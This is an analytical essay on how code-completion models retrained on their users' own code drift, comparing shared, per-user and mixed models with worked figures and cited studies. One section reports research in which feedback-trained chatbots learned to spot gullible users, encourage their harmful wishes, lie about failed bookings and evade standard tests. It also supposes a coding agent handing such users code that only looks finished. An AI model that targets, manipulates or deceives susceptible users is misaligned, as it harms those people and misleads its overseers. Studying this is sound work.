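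Capping users' weights can conflict with weighting them by susceptibility. McMahan and colleagues cap each user's weight to protect privacy, and add random noise to the model's updates so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was used. The noise they need is inversely proportional to users' total weight. Suppose half the users have a susceptibility of 0.9 and half 0.2, and the cap is 1. The first half can't go above 1, so the company has to lower the others to 0.125 to keep the two groups' weights in proportion. The total weight is then 56% of what it would be if everyone had a weight of 1, and the same privacy guarantee takes almost 1.8 times as much noise.

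## Training a separate model for each user or group

Reweighting can change whose preferences count most in a shared model, but the model still settles at one value for everyone. If each user had their own model, retrained only on that user's code, the newer developers' models in the running example could settle at 0.20 and the experienced developers' models at 0.80. The company wouldn't need to estimate anyone's susceptibility to set correcting weights. But each model would learn from much less data, and this would be worst for the most easily influenced users.

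### Where a user's own model settles

Under the mixing rule, a separate model behaves like the one retrained on a single group. Each round multiplies its distance from the user's baseline by s, so it settles at that baseline whenever s is below 1. Other users' baselines don't affect it. A user with s = 1 keeps the model they started with, which presumably reflects everyone's code.

So far this ignores chance. A single user may choose between two conventions only a hundred times between releases. If their baseline is 0.20, the share of A in 100 cases typically varies by about 4 percentage points. The next model learns that error, the user drifts toward it, and part of it returns in the next round's data. If v is the variance of the error from one round, the model's long-run variance V satisfies V = s²V + v, so

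V = v/(1 − s²).

| Susceptibility | Rounds to close 95% of the gap | Long-run variance as a multiple of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 5.3 |

The most susceptible users therefore get the slowest and noisiest correction. With monthly retraining, 29 rounds take almost two and a half years. In the example with 100 cases per round, the model of a user with s = 0.9 would keep varying by about 9 percentage points around the baseline. That user would need five times as much data per round to get a model as steady as that of a user with s = 0.2. Retraining more often would speed up convergence, but each round would contain fewer cases.

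With noise, a user who copies everything doesn't even keep the model they started with. No habit pulls the model back, so chance errors accumulate until one of the two conventions disappears. With 100 cases per round and an even split at the start, the disappearance takes about 140 rounds on average. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves a similar result for a bell-curve model that learns only from its own output: its spread shrinks to zero, though more slowly with more samples per round.

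### Making better use of one user's data

Keeping all of a user's past code would reduce the noise. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a model that retrains on a growing pool of data. Each round adds an unlabeled mixture of real and model-generated data, which resembles the code of a drifting user, with s as the generated share. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the model converges to the truth for any fixed share of real data above zero. It converges as fast as possible if less than half of each new batch is generated. Beyond one half, convergence slows as the generated share rises.

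Their process starts from real data, whereas a personal model would probably start from other people's code. If the company keeps all the old data, new data takes a long time to outweigh that code. Suppose the pool starts with as much general code as each round adds. For a user with s = 0.9, the model then takes about 1,500 rounds to get halfway to their baseline, compared with seven if the company discards old data each round. So the company has to choose between discarding old data, which makes the model vary a lot, and keeping it, which means the model hardly moves.

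A separate model for each user could do better if its training data recorded which code the user had copied. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) analyzes retraining on fresh real data and the previous model's output, with a separate weight for each. It shows that mixing the two without weights is never optimal and can be extremely inefficient when generated data dominate. When there are equal amounts of both, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Giving generated data some weight helps because they carry information from earlier rounds.

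For a user with s = 0.9, a tenth of the code comes from habit. Raising the total weight of that tenth from 0.1 to 0.28 reduces the long-run variance from 5.3v to its minimum of 2.8v. It also closes 95% of the gap in 10 rounds instead of 29.

But an acceptance log can't identify this code. People accept many suggestions that match what they were about to write, so hand-typed code comes mostly from cases where the suggestion was wrong. Suppose a user with a baseline of 0.20 already has a model at 0.20 and accepts every matching suggestion. Half of the cases they type by hand will use A, so giving extra weight to hand-typed code would push the model away from their baseline. Sessions with the assistant switched off don't have this problem, but they would leave even less data for each user.

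### When a separate model misses the baseline

The result for separate models holds only if the company trains each model on all of its user's code. If the company trains only on accepted suggestions, each model moves toward the completion that its user accepts most often. In the running example, newer developers accept the alternative to A more often than A, so their models end up never suggesting A, even though other users' choices no longer affect those models. These developers then use A in 8% of cases, although they would choose it in 20% unaided.

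When users write more for the assistant's benefit, separate models can remove the useful restraint that less sensitive users provide. In the earlier comments example, the shared model settles at 0.6 comments per function. Separate models would settle at 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5 for experienced developers and 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 for newer developers, five times the newer developers' baseline. If a group's sensitivity is above 1, its own model would never settle, although a shared model can if the other users are sufficiently less sensitive.

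### Mixing in other people's data

A common compromise is to train each user's model partly on that user's data, with weight λ, and partly on everyone's, with weight 1 − λ. If P is the average of the pooled code, user i's model settles where

θᵢ = λ[(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ + sᵢθᵢ] + (1 − λ)P.

Solving for θᵢ shows that the user's own baseline has a weight of

λ(1 − sᵢ)/(1 − λsᵢ),

and P has the rest. At λ = 0.8, the user's baseline gets a weight of 0.76 if s = 0.2 but only 0.29 if s = 0.9. A company could tell both users that their models are 80% personal, yet the second user's suggestions would mostly reflect what other people write.

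In return, the second user's model varies less and settles faster. If the pool is large and stable, the long-run variance at s = 0.9 falls from 5.3 to 1.3 times v, and the model closes 95% of the gap to the new stable point in 10 rounds. Pooled data can also stabilize a group's model that would diverge if trained only on that group's data. With sensitivities of 1.2 and 0.2, both groups' models settle as long as λ is below about 0.65.

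With λ = 0.8, the newer developers' model in the running example settles at 0.33 and the experienced developers' model at 0.74. These values are 0.13 and 0.06 from the groups' baselines, compared with 0.40 and 0.20 under full pooling. The compromise removes about two thirds of the mismatch, but newer developers are still twice as far from what they want as experienced developers are. This ratio is the same for any λ below 1 if the groups supply equal data and have the same λ.

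Giving susceptible users a higher λ would help. A user with s = 0.9 would need λ = 0.97 to have as much influence over their own model as a user with s = 0.2 has at λ = 0.8. But a company would probably choose λ by testing how well each version predicts a user's recent code, which would favor a lower λ for susceptible users. If the shared model is 40 percentage points from the baseline of a user with s = 0.9, that user's code is only 4 points from the model, so personalization would appear to offer almost no benefit.

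Another option is for each user's model to draw on the models of similar users. In *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) do this for federated learning, in which users' devices train models on local data and share only the models. Their system, Feroma, compares short statistical summaries of users' data and gives more weight to models trained on similar data. Across six benchmarks, its average accuracy was up to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best competing methods. They note that fully personal models work well when each user has plenty of data but generalize poorly to new users and unfamiliar data.

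Similarity between users is harder to judge when the model influences the data. Suppose a company has one model at 0.20 and another at 0.80, and after each round it assigns every user to the model closest to their recent code. A newer developer who belongs with the first model but starts with the second writes A in 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 56% of cases, which is closer to 0.80 than to 0.20, so the developer stays with the wrong model. The same happens to any misassigned user with a susceptibility above one half, since their code has moved more than halfway toward the wrong model. Feroma blends models instead of choosing one, but it would also overestimate how much such a user resembles the wrong group.

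### Evidence from personalized code completion

Experiments on personalized completion show that training on a developer's own code helps, but few developers write enough of it. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, built models for 136 developers who had contributed Java code to the open-source organizations Apache and Spring. They hid the ends of lines that a developer had added and asked the model to fill them in. They tested on each developer's 500 most recent examples.

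One study of 136 developers took a small model trained on about 1.4 million general examples and trained it further. One version used a developer's own earlier code, between 1,000 and 46,600 examples. Another used code from all the studied developers in that person's organization, usually hundreds of thousands of examples. Training on the developer's own code significantly increased the number of exactly correct completions for 41 of the 136 developers, while training on the organization's code did so for 87.

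The larger data set explains much of this difference. For 20 developers, Giagnorio and colleagues repeated the comparison with the organization's data cut to the size of the developer's. Training on the developer's own code then produced significantly more exact matches for five developers, while training on the organization's code did so for none. Personal data are therefore more useful per example, but there are usually too few examples. Only 36 of the 818 Spring contributors whose histories the researchers processed had enough code to be included. An assistant's logs would probably provide more examples than accepted commits do, but users who rarely open the assistant would still have very few.

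Code Llama, a bigger model with 7 billion parameters, also benefited, although its training data probably already included much of this code. The organization's data significantly helped 11 of 20 developers, and the developer's own data helped seven. Code Llama is small and old by current standards, so the size of the gain may differ for today's assistants.

The largest gains came from developers who wrote a lot of repetitive code specific to their projects, so the gains don't show that the models learned personal taste. For one Apache developer, the general model completed 26% of the test examples correctly, compared with 39% for the model trained on the developer's own code and 83% for the one trained on the organization's code. Colleagues' code apparently provides much of what a model needs, such as function names and the usual way to call those functions.

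*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) reports similar benefits from training on large private repositories. Customized models outperformed ready-made ones, even ones that could look up relevant code, and small customized models gave users a better experience than ready-made models ten times their size.

More recent work trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model, for each repository. *Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with training a single adapter for all repositories, and with training one network on all the repositories to read a repository's code and produce an adapter for it. The task was to fill in the expected result of a test in a Python project.

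| How the test questions were chosen | One shared adapter | One adapter per repository | Adapter generated from the repository's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from one snapshot of the repository | 50.4% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| From later changes than the training questions | 61.3% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

Separate adapters beat the shared one by 13.6 percentage points in the first test but by only 2.9 in the second test, which is closer to how people use an assistant. The generated adapters did at least as well as separate ones in both tests, so a company may get most of the benefit without dividing its data. During training, Hotsko and colleagues picked a repository at random and then an example from it, so that repositories with a lot of data wouldn't dominate.

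These accuracy tests all used existing code, so the personalized models couldn't influence it. They show that a model can learn to predict the code of a particular developer or project, but not where repeated retraining on code written with the model's help would lead.

### One shared model that tells users apart

A shared model can also give users different suggestions if its input shows who they are or what they want. The code around the cursor often shows this, as do instruction files. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an analysis of 401 open-source repositories in which developers used Cursor's rule files to record project norms and constrain the assistant. A company could also give the model a user's recent acceptance rate, which Jiang and colleagues found very useful for predicting whether the user would accept the next suggestion.

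With perfect cues, one model can behave like many separate ones. Imperfect cues mix the groups' data. Suppose the model learns a separate value for each of two cues, one that suggests a newer developer and one that suggests an experienced developer. In the running example, with susceptibilities of 0.6 and 0.2, it settles at these values:

| How often the cue is right | Value for the "newer" cue | Value for the "experienced" cue |
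|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the cue to a developer's group is right 90% of the time, the model is 0.11 from newer developers' baseline but 0.03 from experienced developers'. A session by an experienced developer has twice the influence of one by a newer developer, so misidentifying experienced developers worsens the other group's suggestions more than misidentifying newer developers does.

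Telling users apart can also harm the ones who are easily influenced. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for therapy-like advice, and some were "gameable", meaning harmful behavior could win their approval. Each user's introduction hinted at their character, such as whether they were gullible or made their own decisions.

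Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could recognize them from other differences in the introductions, without being told that they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a booking task, the chatbot trained on the filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

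If a pooled model couldn't tell users apart, training would have done little to make it favor 2% of them over the rest. In this experiment, easily influenced users didn't change how the model treated others, but it treated them worst. Williams and colleagues expect models trained for individual users to make the problem worse. Language models supplied the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users are easily influenced, and it didn't involve code. A coding agent might fail in a comparable way by learning which users accept work without running it and giving them code that only looks finished.

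Later work with real users suggests that people may not notice when an assistant adapts to them. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 participants used AI to build a personal website. Thirteen said the result was personalized, but they meant its content, and none of them mentioned the interface design or code structure, where the researchers also found signs of personalization. Participants who didn't plan or state what they wanted often adopted the model's template. In a group of ten who planned before building, six made multi-page sites with different layouts. Context helps a shared model only if it reveals the relevant preference, and users without firm preferences may reveal very little.

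### When users share a codebase

Separate models can still influence each other when people work on the same code. Programmers on a team edit each other's files, so one person's records may include code that colleagues wrote with their own assistants. Suppose a tenth of the code in each developer's records comes from the other group. The two models in the running example then settle at 0.33 and 0.74, the same values as with λ = 0.8. There, a fifth of the training signal comes from the pool and half of the pool comes from the other group, so the other group's code also has a weight of a tenth.

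The company could use version history to exclude colleagues' lines from a user's training data, but the assistant would still read those lines when making suggestions. If a colleague has annotated every function in a file, the assistant will probably suggest more annotations there, even if its model was trained on someone who dislikes them. A reviewer's preferences also enter colleagues' models through code review.

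Shared code can also make a group of models harder to stabilize. The condition on average sensitivity from Li and colleagues assumes that each population responds only to its own model. They contrast this with earlier work by Narang and others, in which each learner's data depend on everyone's models. That work guarantees a stable outcome if the sum of the squared sensitivities is below (γ/β)². If the sensitivities are equal, each must be below γ/β divided by the square root of the number of learners. For a team of 25, the limit is a fifth of the limit for one person working alone. Above the limit, this guarantee no longer applies, but the models may still converge.

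For many conventions, a team doesn't want a separate model for each member, because a file in which half the functions have annotations is harder to maintain than one with a consistent style. One model or adapter per repository fits this better and has more data to learn from, but influence is again unequal within the team. In a team of three newer developers and one experienced developer who supply equal amounts of code, the experienced developer has 40% of the influence, and the model settles at 0.44, above the average baseline of 0.35. The team could instead agree on a convention and put it in the repository's instruction file, where it would apply to everyone's suggestions whatever their susceptibility.
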